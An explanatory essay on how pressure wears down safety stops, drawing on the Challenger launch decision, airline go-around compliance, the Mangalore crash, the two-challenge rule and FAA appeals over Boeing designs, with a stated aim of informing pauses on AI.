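# Pressure to override safety stops: how aviation, nuclear power and hospitals handle it, and what that offers for pauses on AI

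## Safety stops, overrides and the pressure to continue

A safety stop, or hold, is a rule, order, alarm or decision that halts an activity until someone has dealt with a stated danger. Pilots, reactor operators and nurses work under many of them, and AI companies have imposed a few on their own models. Stopping causes delays and costs money, and the people affected can usually ask for permission to continue. They may be right to ask, but they can also ask again if refused, and the person who answers may be tired or may depend on them for business.

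A lifeguard who closes a beach until the current drops has imposed a safety stop. A *hard stop* is one that a person cannot pass without someone else's permission. For example, a self-service till locks when a customer scans a bottle of wine, and a member of staff has to approve the sale. A *soft stop*, such as the low-tyre-pressure light in a car, is a warning that the person may pass alone, sometimes after giving a reason. An *override* means going ahead while a stop still applies, with or without permission, as a driver does by seeing the tyre light and driving on.

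Someone who thinks a stop is wrong can *appeal* by formally asking a person other than the first decision-maker to review it, as a car owner does when requesting a second examiner after a failed inspection. *Escalation* passes a disagreement to a higher or more independent person under a rule set beforehand. For example, a school might have a rule that the head teacher decides whenever a parent and a class teacher disagree about taking a feverish child on a trip. *Wear-down* is the weakening of a stop through repeated requests, alarms or exceptions, without new evidence that it is safe to continue. For example, a teenager asks for the car on an icy night at six, seven and eight, and gets the keys at nine even though the road is still as icy as it was at six.

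### The Challenger launch decision

On the night of 27 January 1986, NASA and a contractor argued by telephone over whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Few decisions of this kind are as well documented as theirs. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that June, questioned the main participants, and they disagreed on several points.

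Morton Thiokol, in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each booster was made in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint between segments had to seal in the hot gas within a fraction of a second of ignition. If the primary ring leaked, the secondary ring might hold, but since December 1982 NASA had classed the joint as having no dependable backup.

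Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall as low as 18°F overnight, and rubber stiffens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and hot gas had got past primary rings and blackened the grease behind them. This time the engineers expected the rings to be at 27 to 29°F. They had less than an hour to prepare fourteen charts. In a teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, gave their advice not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

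Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project at Marshall, objected that the data were inconclusive. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to predict which joints would leak. He argued that even if the primary ring was slow to seal, the joint would still have one effective seal. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a launch rule on joint temperature on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy accepted that he might have used some of those words, but said that people had taken them out of context and that he doubted they had gone out over the phone line. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was appalled at Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against its advice.

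Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting*, his account of the evening, that NASA asked him several times to quantify his concern. He could not, and said he had been trying to get more data since October.

At this point the stop had held. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, had declined to recommend a launch, and Hardy had said he would not go ahead without the company's agreement. Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the call.

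The five-minute break from the call lasted thirty minutes. With the telephone muted, Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, until each gave up because nobody seemed to be listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then made the decision without the engineers. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Mason said it had brought out something the earlier talk had not made clear, that an O-ring in tests still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. Boisjoly replied that this missed the engineers' concern, which was that a cold ring might not seat in time, however much erosion it could withstand.

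At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out reasons for launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. At Kennedy Space Center, Thiokol's representative, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay and was told that the decision was not his concern. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning, when the air temperature was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

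The officials with the final say knew nothing of the argument. NASA's launch approvals rose through numbered levels, from the contractors at Level IV to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, at Level I. Mulloy's booster project sat at Level III, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at Level II. After a first call early that evening, Reinartz's deputy thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. Reinartz had not understood the call that way, and he confirmed to the Presidential Commission that he decided not to take the matter to Level II. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy's explanation was that the question belonged to Level III, which had resolved it, and that nobody had broken a launch rule.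 The Presidential Commission noted with some surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

Moore, Aldrich and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director added that he would have held the launch if he had. He said this in hindsight, but the Presidential Commission also judged it highly unlikely that officials who knew all the facts would have gone ahead. Thiokol's reversal had meanwhile left no disagreement on paper for anyone to escalate. At five in the morning, Marshall's director, William Lucas, learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching, but in the same conversation he saw the signed fax recommending it and took the matter as closed.

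### Who has to prove what

When the chairman asked Lund why he had changed his mind, Lund said that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol tried and could not. The burden of proof had moved from the people who wanted to launch to the people who wanted to wait, and Lund said he noticed this only several days later. Boisjoly argues that under NASA's usual rule, Mulloy's verdict that the data were inconclusive should have been enough to stop the launch.

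The burden of proof matters only when the evidence about a danger is inconclusive, and then it decides the outcome. Inconclusive data lead to a delay if the side that wants to proceed must prove that launching is safe, but to a launch if the side that wants to wait must prove that it is dangerous. On 27 January the evidence was bound to be weak, because no shuttle had flown with its O-rings near 29°F. Even McDonald, who argued for delay to the end, told the Presidential Commission that a lot of the data were inconclusive. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved the seals would fail, since five of the six joints of that type did not fail.

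The flight records contained better evidence. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no pattern with temperature. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after the data were known. Nobody compared the flights this way that night. Perhaps nobody would have done so under the usual rule either, but NASA would then have needed an argument that 29°F was safe, and the engineers would not have had to find the pattern in an hour.

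NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. At a hearing that year, the head of the inquiry into the loss complained that the agency's approach was still "you've got to prove to me that something is unsafe", Spaceflight Now reported.

### Production pressure and the normalization of deviance

Thiokol's managers accepted a burden that had never been theirs. The Presidential Commission concluded that they reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. A teaching case, the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, adds that they feared Thiokol would lose its position as the only supplier of the boosters. Pressure from schedule, cost or competition on people who decide about safety is called *production pressure*.

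A schedule can create production pressure without an order from above. The Presidential Commission investigated rumours that outsiders had pushed for the Challenger launch and found no evidence for them, but it did find that NASA had a schedule it could not keep. The agency had announced a goal of 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, which already strained it, and planned 15 for 1986. To get Challenger ready, technicians took 45 of the about 300 parts they needed from other shuttles. Some workers at Kennedy were working 72 hours a week.

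Repeated exceptions were wearing down the safety stop on the O-rings well before January 1986. In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed and that gas had eaten into the secondary one. Mulloy put a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, a formal hold pending a solution or good reason to think the problem would not recur. He then waived it for every later flight, six times in a row before Challenger. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the file, although nobody had yet fixed the seals. The engineer who had drafted the request told the Presidential Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff marked the file closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, so the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

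The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake made by people who were following procedure. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she reached that view after ten years and many NASA documents. She had started in 1986, looking for an example of organizational misconduct, and at first believed that the managers had knowingly broken the rules to stay on schedule. But a waiver at NASA was a signed record that an extra review had taken place. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman on the booster charts, also appeared on the charts for other parts of the shuttle. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that found it safe to fly with eroded rings. Vaughan also notes that of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch,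 which made the split between engineers and managers look sharper than it was.

She calls what happened the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organization gradually comes to accept something that was once a warning sign by its own standards. With the O-rings, the same steps repeated. Engineers found damage after a flight, and NASA formally recorded it as a possible danger. The engineers studied it, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return became a precedent. The original design allowed for no erosion at all, but by 1985 engineers were comparing new damage with the damage on earlier flights, so the standard fell without anyone having to decide to lower it. On this view, dismissing the managers would have achieved little, because their successors would have faced the same budget and the same precedents.

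Vaughan is persuasive about the long run-up to the Challenger disaster, but less so about the launch constraint. She holds that a constraint guaranteed an extra review and was never meant to halt flights. Yet under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint stayed in force until someone had solved the problem or could show that it would not occur on the flight in question. The Presidential Commission also found that NASA required Marshall to report constraints to Level II, and that Marshall had not done so. Her theory would predict that a rule's working meaning could drift this far, but the drift also means that her claim that nobody broke the rules is too strong. Boisjoly had a different complaint, and told her "You make us sound like puppets" after reading her manuscript.

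### The arithmetic of asking again

Production pressure makes any one review more likely to go wrong. Repetition does damage even if every review is as good as the last.

Take a stop that is justified, and suppose that each review of it has a probability p of lifting it by mistake. The review leaves the stop in place with probability 1 − p. If n reviews are independent, all of them leave it in place with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one lifts it is

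1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 5% and n = 10 that comes to about 40%.

| Chance that one review wrongly lifts the stop | After 5 reviews | After 10 reviews | After 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The total risk grows because a "no" can be followed by another request, while a "yes" ends the matter. To keep the total risk over ten reviews down to 5%, each review could go wrong no more than about once in 200 times.

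Real reviews are often not independent. They share data, reviewers and blind spots, so one review's result helps predict the next one's. If every review repeats the first, the risk of lifting a justified stop stays at 5% however many reviews there are. Cases in between are more realistic. Suppose that a tenth of justified stops are hard to judge, that each review wrongly lifts these half the time, and that no review lifts the rest. A single review then lifts 5% of justified stops on average, but ten reviews lift only about 10%.

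Dependence between reviews can also make things worse. If each refusal leaves the reviewer more tired or the schedule tighter, p rises with each request. If p starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per request, the chance of a wrong release within ten requests is 63%. p also rises when applicants can choose their reviewer and look for a lenient one. A formula that is always correct uses a separate probability for each review, which is the chance that it lifts the stop given that every earlier review refused. The chance of a wrong release is then one minus the product of the chances that each review holds.

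Challenger fits the worse kind of dependence better than the simple formula. The people who reversed the recommendation at 11 p.m. had made or backed it two hours earlier, and in between they had heard their customer express displeasure.

### When going ahead is right

Still, a stop should sometimes give way. Some stops are false alarms. Most alarms from hospital bedside monitors, for example, call for no action, and a nurse who treated each one as an emergency would have little time for patients. Stopping can also cause harm. Researchers ended one hospital trial early because a hard stop in the drug-ordering software had delayed treatment that patients needed. An ambulance driver goes through a red light because waiting might kill the patient, but slows down and sounds the siren. The siren is a *compensating measure*, an extra precaution taken in exchange for permission to continue.

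NASA did act on some warnings. Vaughan points out that it had delayed this Challenger flight three times and the Columbia flight before it seven times, and that the same booster engineers had once held up a launch for two months. Mulloy was probably right that a 53°F limit could keep the programme from flying for weeks in winter. If the rings had been sound at 29°F, NASA would have lost those weeks without making the flights any safer.

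Reviewing a safety stop repeatedly makes it more likely to be lifted, whether it is a false alarm or justified. Suppose that each review wrongly upholds a false alarm 30% of the time and wrongly lifts a justified stop 5% of the time. After three independent reviews, fewer than 3% of false alarms are still in force, but about 14% of justified stops have been lifted. Whether repeated review is worthwhile depends on how many of the stops are false alarms and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

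## Unstable landings: a stop rule that pilots rarely follow

Airline pilots break one safety stop far more often than they obey it, largely because they regard it as a false alarm. It applies in the last minutes of a flight, when the aircraft should be descending steadily enough to need only small corrections from the crew. Airlines set limits for speed, rate of descent, alignment with the runway and *configuration* (wheels down, wing flaps set for landing). FOCA's *Unstabilised approaches* (2025), a page from the Swiss civil aviation office, lists much the same elements. An approach is *unstable* if it is outside any of the limits at a set height above the ground. Typical limits are 10 knots above the target landing speed and a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute.

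If an approach is still unstable at a set height, the crew must *go around*, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again. In 2000 the Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit, recommended setting that height at 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. The rule is compulsory, but nobody outside the cockpit has to approve the landing, so in practice it works like a soft stop.

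### How often crews comply

Up to 4% of all approaches are unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that only about 3% of these end in a go-around. At the 4% rate, 40,000 of every million approaches should end in a go-around because they are unstable, but only about 1,200 do. Blajev and Curtis led the project, which the Flight Safety Foundation started in 2011 to find out why so few unstable approaches end in a go-around.

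Some organizations that track compliance told the project off the record that their compliance rates had been between 3% and 5% for years. A couple of airlines said theirs were close to 100%. If that is true, pilots can follow the rule, but the rates are hard to compare because airlines count differently. Many flight-data programmes flag an approach only if it breaks more than one limit, although breaking one is enough to require a go-around. Blajev and Curtis ask why pilots should worry about approaches that their managers have chosen not to hear about.

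Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026) calls continuing an unstable approach "insidious" because crews and airlines can take each safe landing as proof that the margin was big enough. Its data for 2024 and 2025 indicate that an adverse event is 80 to 100 times more likely when crews continue an unstable approach. Bad weather may account for part of that ratio, since it both upsets approaches and makes landings harder, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

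The project's headline estimate, that going around could prevent 54% of all airline accidents, is weaker. The 54% is 83% of the 65% that happen during approach and landing. But the 83% comes from a study of aircraft that ran off runways, and other landing accidents may be harder to prevent. Also, about half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had flown a stable approach and got into trouble only afterwards.

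Compliance does not seem to have improved much since 2017. AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a trade-press report on the British notice, says incident reports and airlines' safety data showed a worsening trend. In the United States, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team has described go-around rates from unstable approaches as low, with only a marginal recent increase.

### Why pilots land anyway

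The project surveyed 2,340 pilots online and asked each to recall one unstable approach in detail. If pilots had gone around from one unstable approach and landed from another in the previous five years, the researchers randomly assigned which kind they would describe, so that the results would not simply compare cautious pilots with bold ones. However, the two groups made up 16% and 36% of the sample, so either the assignment was uneven or more people dropped out of one group. This makes the result less reliable than the design suggests.

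The groups differed most in how dangerous the approach had seemed. On a six-point scale of how risky or unmanageable it had been, pilots who went around averaged 4.2 and those who landed averaged 2.4. The pilots who landed rated their own experience as the strongest influence on their decision, at 2.7 out of 4, followed by the competence of the crew. They rated commercial pressure, such as passengers' connections, at 1.6 and pressure from the company below 1.3. They may not have noticed the pressures on them, and they were recalling events from about three years earlier. Still, their answers describe a different situation from the Challenger teleconference, since most of them thought, correctly, that they could manage the landing.

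Pilots who had landed from an unstable approach tended to agree that they should not have, but they also tended to call their company's criteria unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis suspect that this complaint is partly a rationalization, and they describe the whole pattern as a normalization of deviance.

Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. The prompts may not have caused the go-arounds, because a frightening approach makes a colleague more likely to speak up and the captain more likely to abandon the landing.

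Fear of punishment explains little of the non-compliance. Only 3% to 7% of the pilots in each group said that their company reprimanded people for going around, while 43% to 50% said that it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. Blajev and Curtis recommend that every airline adopt a *no-fault go-around policy*, a promise not to penalize a crew for going around, even if the landing would have been fine. Such a policy would remove a reason to land that most pilots who landed did not think they had.

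Few managers knew how low compliance was. In a second survey, 34 of 128 airline managers were willing to estimate the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20%.

### Moving the line

The project proposed a stricter rule that would apply to fewer approaches. The proposal follows pilots' view that an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and descent rate until about 500 feet.

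| Height above ground | Guidance of 2000 | Proposal of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Go around if unstable in cloud | Have wheels and flaps set for landing; continue only if the aircraft can be stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Go around if unstable in clear weather | Be fully stable; continue only if the aircraft can be stable by 300 feet |
| 300 feet | Have the wings level after a circling approach | Go around without hesitation if unstable |

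The 300-foot line is based on how long the engines take to reach the power needed to climb, which US rules limit to eight seconds. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, twice the normal rate, loses 25 feet a second, or 200 feet in that time. That leaves 100 feet to spare, even on the pessimistic assumption that the descent does not slow while the engines speed up.

The main argument for the change is that going around has its own dangers. Crews can lose control during the climb or come too close to other traffic, and a short-haul pilot goes around only once or twice a year. About one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, though crews may be more likely to report the ones that went badly. In the project's data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around on 0.29% of approaches. If every unstable approach also ended in a go-around, there would be roughly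 fourteen times as many, and some would be riskier than the landings they replaced.

Under the new approach, as Curtis described it in Premium on Safety (2020), a crew slightly outside the guidance may continue if it can reasonably expect to be within it at the next height. An obvious objection is that this rewards pilots for breaking the rule. They ignored the limit at 1,000 feet, so it moves to 300 feet, and the next generation may ignore that one too. NASA's standard for O-rings fell in a similar way.

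There is a partial answer to this. Unlike NASA, the project argued for its change openly, calculated the remaining margin and asked for a trial before the Foundation adopted it. People also learn to ignore a rule that is triggered too often, as doctors do when hospital software warns them about too many prescriptions. But the proposal relies partly on the judgement of the pilots who were breaking the rule, and it is safer only if they obey the new limit. If 97% of crews still landed when their approach was unstable at 300 feet, the industry would have given up 700 feet of margin for nothing. A trial would therefore need to measure how often crews obey the 300-foot limit, as well as whether they prefer it.

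The project also proposed changing what pilots say to each other. On every approach, the pilot who is not making the decision would call out at each height whether the aircraft is stable. If it is not, that pilot would repeat the call, for example every 100 feet, and finally say "go around". Because the call comes on every flight, making it does not imply criticism of the captain.

### Three calls at Mangalore

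On 22 May 2010 an Air India Express Boeing 737 from Dubai ran off the end of the runway at Mangalore, in southern India, and fell into a gorge. Of the 166 people aboard, 158 died. The official inquiry, *Report on Accident to Air India Express Boeing 737-800 Aircraft VT-AXV* (Gokhale, 2010), reconstructed the approach from the flight recorders.

The captain, Zlatko Glusica, had slept in his seat for at least an hour and forty minutes of the flight. A ground radar failure delayed the descent, and neither pilot planned for it properly, so the aircraft came in at almost twice the normal height. About two miles out, the first officer, H. S. Ahluwalia, said it was too high. Glusica exclaimed "Oh my God", switched off the autopilot and dived toward the runway.

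Ahluwalia first suggested going around at 6:03:53 a.m., in what Gokhale calls a mild, querying tone. Glusica replied that they had been following the wrong guidance signal, and kept descending. Thirteen seconds later Ahluwalia again called for a go-around, saying the approach was unstabilised, while an automatic alarm sounded for the descent rate, which reached almost 4,000 feet per minute. The controller asked whether the aircraft was established on its landing path. It was not, but Glusica pressed Ahluwalia to answer "affirmative", and the controller cleared them to land. The "pull up" alarm then sounded for about ten seconds.

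Ahluwalia made his third call, "Go around, Captain", over the tower's radio channel at 6:04:38, three seconds before the first wheel touched the ground. The aircraft settled about 5,200 feet along the 8,033-foot runway. Glusica braked, but within seconds he tried to take off again, which Boeing's procedures forbid once a pilot has selected reverse thrust. Gokhale concluded that the aircraft could have stopped in the area beyond the runway if Glusica had instead braked as hard as possible.

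Ahluwalia had recognized the danger and named the right response, but he never took the controls. Colleagues knew him as a stickler for procedure, and he had once complained in writing about another captain. The inquiry blamed a steep *authority gradient*, a large gap in standing between a captain whom some colleagues described as always sure he was right and a first officer who wanted to avoid conflict. It also found the instructions ambiguous about whether a first officer could start a go-around. The airline allowed only captains to land at Mangalore, which is unlikely to have made it easier for him to take over. Reactor operators at Watts Bar in Tennessee also objected and then gave way in 2015.

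Gokhale asked India's aviation regulator to set out what a first officer should do when the captain does not go around in time, and to state clearly which go-arounds would not lead to an incident report or punishment. The inquiry doubted that fear of a report had influenced Glusica, since such a bad landing would have brought him a reprimand anyway.

In August 2020, a captain at the same airline again ignored a co-pilot's calls to go around, and the plane crashed at Kozhikode. Phadnis reported in *Business Standard* that investigators named the captain's decision to continue an unstabilised approach as the probable cause.

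### The two-challenge rule

Some airlines use a *two-challenge rule* for when a captain does not respond. A pilot who sees a dangerous deviation says so, and says it again if the pilot flying does not respond adequately. If the second challenge also gets no adequate response, the pilot who raised the concern may take control. A junior pilot therefore does not have to judge, in the last minute of a flight, whether the captain has had enough chances.

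Airlines developed the rule for incapacitated pilots, such as one who has had a stroke and may sit upright with both hands on the controls, saying nothing. Glusica was talking and flying the aircraft, so whether the rule would have covered him depends on what counts as an answer. His remark about the guidance signal met the first challenge if any reply is enough. But if the rule requires a correction or a go-around, Ahluwalia could have taken over soon after his second call, which came 35 seconds before touchdown. The engines would have needed about eight of those seconds to build up thrust. Taking over is also risky, because a captain who disagrees may fight for the controls close to the ground.

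Hospitals have borrowed the rule but changed its last step. TeamSTEPPS, a US government teamwork course, teaches staff to voice a concern at least twice and, if nobody acts on it, to take stronger action or go to a supervisor. Going to a supervisor works only if there is time to find one.

### Does training people to challenge work?

Most of the experiments have taken place in simulated operating theatres, where an actor playing a senior colleague can make a dangerous mistake without hurting anyone. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), May Pian-Smith and colleagues put trainee anaesthetists through one scenario, taught them the rule and then put them through a second scenario. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more clearly the second time. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice alone might account for some of the gain.

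Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, ran a randomized trial with 71 practising anaesthetists. Before a simulated operation, one group attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up and the other did not. The simulation gave both groups reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The groups did not differ significantly. Participants said afterwards that they had held back because they were unsure of the problem, respected the other person's experience or worried about the repercussions.

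A year later, Zeev Friedman and colleagues found in *Challenging Authority During an Emergency* that a lesson on challenging a superior had a clear effect. They randomly assigned 50 second-year trainees to that lesson or to one on handling crises in general. Two weeks later, each trainee faced a senior doctor who made plainly wrong decisions while a simulated patient could not breathe. Raters who did not know which lesson a trainee had attended scored the first group's challenges higher.

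Trainees may be easier to teach than established doctors, or it may be easier to speak up when the mistake is obvious. The trials are too few and too small to tell. They also mainly measured what people said. Ahluwalia said "go around" three times, and training him to say it more firmly would still have left him unsure whether he was allowed to take the controls.

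## Boeing and the FAA: appeals against safety findings

The first officer at Mangalore had 45 seconds between his first and last calls to go around, but an engineer who objects to an aircraft's design usually has months and can put the objection in writing to a senior official. In the United States, that official works at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. The FAA's approval is a hard stop because no airline may put a new aircraft into service without it. In two disputes over Boeing aircraft, FAA managers let the company go ahead against the advice of their own specialists. Congress then passed a law creating a formal appeal procedure that both the specialists and the company can use.

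### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

According to Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a new airliner needs a *type certificate* for its design, a *production certificate* for the factory's ability to build that design reliably, and an *airworthiness certificate* for each finished aircraft. A manufacturer that modifies an existing design can apply for an amended type certificate instead of starting again. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, fifty years after the first 737. The manufacturer has to show that its design meets the rules, so the burden of proof is on the side that wants to go ahead.

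The FAA delegates some of its checks, as Congress has encouraged it to do. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, Boeing runs a unit of its own employees who inspect and approve work on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft better than most outsiders could, but their employer has a delivery schedule to meet. A separate FAA office oversees the unit.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee then investigated how delegation had worked. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a survey Boeing ran in 2016 among its delegated employees. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of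 the 737 MAX programme told investigators they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

Some objections never reached the FAA. Both 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down if one sensor failed. In 2016 a Boeing employee with authority delegated by the FAA questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. Boeing reviewed the concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. No rule required anyone to tell the FAA, and nobody did. Senior NASA officials similarly did not hear about the O-ring dispute before the Challenger launch, because people below them considered it resolved.

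### The 737 MAX rudder cables

A jet engine can break apart in flight and throw pieces of metal through the fuselage. In 1989 fragments from the tail engine of a DC-10 cut the hydraulic lines to its rudder and other controls, and 112 people died when the plane crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Federal rules require manufacturers to take design precautions to "minimize the hazards" of such a failure. On the 737, fragments could hit the cable that controls the rudder.

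The FAA had raised this with Boeing in 1997, while considering an earlier version of the 737. It believed that the controls near the engines should have more backup and more distance between them, but did not require either. It also warned that the question would reopen if the 737 got new engines, as it later did with the MAX.

In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show that the 737 MAX met the rule without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to sign the paper describing it. Their refusal triggered a safety review by a four-member board, which asked a panel of four other engineers and two managers to examine the question. In January 2017 the panel concluded that the managers' method fell short of the level of safety the rule required, and the board agreed.

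The board could only make recommendations. The responsible manager replied that the deciding authority had considered its advice and found that the FAA had followed all its rules, orders and procedures. Two months after the panel reported, the FAA approved the aircraft. The House committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise: 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot. The committee accepted that managers may overrule their experts, but called it "extraordinarily unusual" to overrule so many without a persuasive rebuttal. Managers at the US nuclear regulator also overruled their experts in 2001, over the Davis-Besse reactor.

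The committee's account includes no appeal by Boeing in this dispute. FAA managers had already proposed a solution the company could accept, so the objections came from the specialists. Much depended on the word "minimize", which does not specify how much redesign is enough. Engineers can nearly always think of another precaution, and the managers might have argued that this one would cost too much for the risk it removed. The specialists had asked whether the design was safe enough, but the managers' recorded answer was about procedure.

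### The 787's copper foil

The second dispute lasted a week. More than half of the Boeing 787 is carbon-fibre composite, which conducts electricity poorly, so lightning could heat the wing enough to ignite the fuel inside. Boeing originally put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current. In late 2018 it decided the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before seeking the FAA's approval.

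On 22 February 2019, the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change because its experts thought that removing the foil increased the risk of a fuel-tank fire. Boeing appealed to FAA managers, who reversed the decision on 1 March and allowed Boeing to continue without the foil. The House committee does not give the managers' technical reasons.

The specialists kept objecting. In June, one wrote to colleagues that Boeing was "rushing the certification" so it could deliver aircraft. Another complained to management that the FAA was delegating the safety assessment to Boeing because the agency could not do the work itself in time for the delivery schedule.

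An FAA official told the investigators, in confidence, that building the wings first was a way to game the system. If the FAA refuses a design before production starts, the manufacturer loses a design improvement. Once the manufacturer has built 40 sets of wings, a refusal may cost it millions of dollars, and it can cite that loss to the managers who hear its appeal. An applicant can therefore increase the production pressure on the regulator by building before it asks for approval.

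Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with Boeing building the altered aircraft before the FAA approved the change. He told the investigators that manufacturers "can produce anything they want" but cannot deliver anything without FAA approval, so the financial risk was Boeing's. He also said he had not known about the dispute until the committee raised it in November 2019. He was right about deliveries, since no customer received an altered aircraft before approval. But the risk stays with Boeing only if FAA managers ignore its losses when deciding whether to approve a change, and the specialists doubted that they would.

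### Were the specialists right?

Neither crash settles these disputes, because neither involved the rudder cable or the foil. Later events did settle an earlier dispute, over the 787's lithium batteries. During certification, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. According to G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to the House committee, managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which chose not to use an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced fire and smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

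These examples show that managers can be wrong, but not how often. The committee's Democratic staff were looking for failures, so they had little reason to investigate cases where a manager rightly overruled an overcautious engineer. Collins was also on the board that lost the argument over the rudder cable. But an internal FAA survey found widespread concern that the agency's safety leaders cared too much about business outcomes for industry. One employee complained that experts did not get "an explanation about why a different decision was made".

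FAA Administrator Steve Dickson disagreed. On the day Collins testified, he told the committee that "the system is not broken," though he added that every process needs improvement, according to ATW's *Dickson still confident in FAA certification process*. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee thought this made matters worse, because it meant that an aircraft model that crashed twice in five months could have met the rules.

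### The appeal process that Congress created

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its appeal provisions, now in 49 U.S.C. § 44704, let a manufacturer or an FAA certification employee challenge a decision, "finding of compliance or noncompliance, or other act" by the FAA on whether a design meets the rules. Whoever appeals must have been directly involved in the matter and must argue that the decision was "erroneous or inconsistent with" the law, the regulations or the FAA's own guidance.

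FAA engineers who think their managers have wrongly approved a design can therefore appeal on the same terms as Boeing. But while a manufacturer initially has to prove that its design complies, an engineer who appeals after managers have accepted the design has to show that the managers made a mistake.

The Act gave the FAA 60 days to set up the process, and the agency took two years. Its order, *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Issue Resolution and Appeal Processes* (2023), took effect on 1 January 2023. It also allows appeals by designees, private individuals who make checks on the FAA's behalf.

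| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| File the appeal | 10 business days after learning of the decision |
| Appoint a panel of three FAA employees | 10 business days after the FAA receives the appeal |
| Assemble the case file | 15 business days after the FAA receives the appeal |
| Send the file to the panel and both sides | 3 more business days |
| Propose a decision | 15 business days after the panel receives the file |
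| Pass the proposal to the Associate Administrator for Aviation Safety | 3 more business days |

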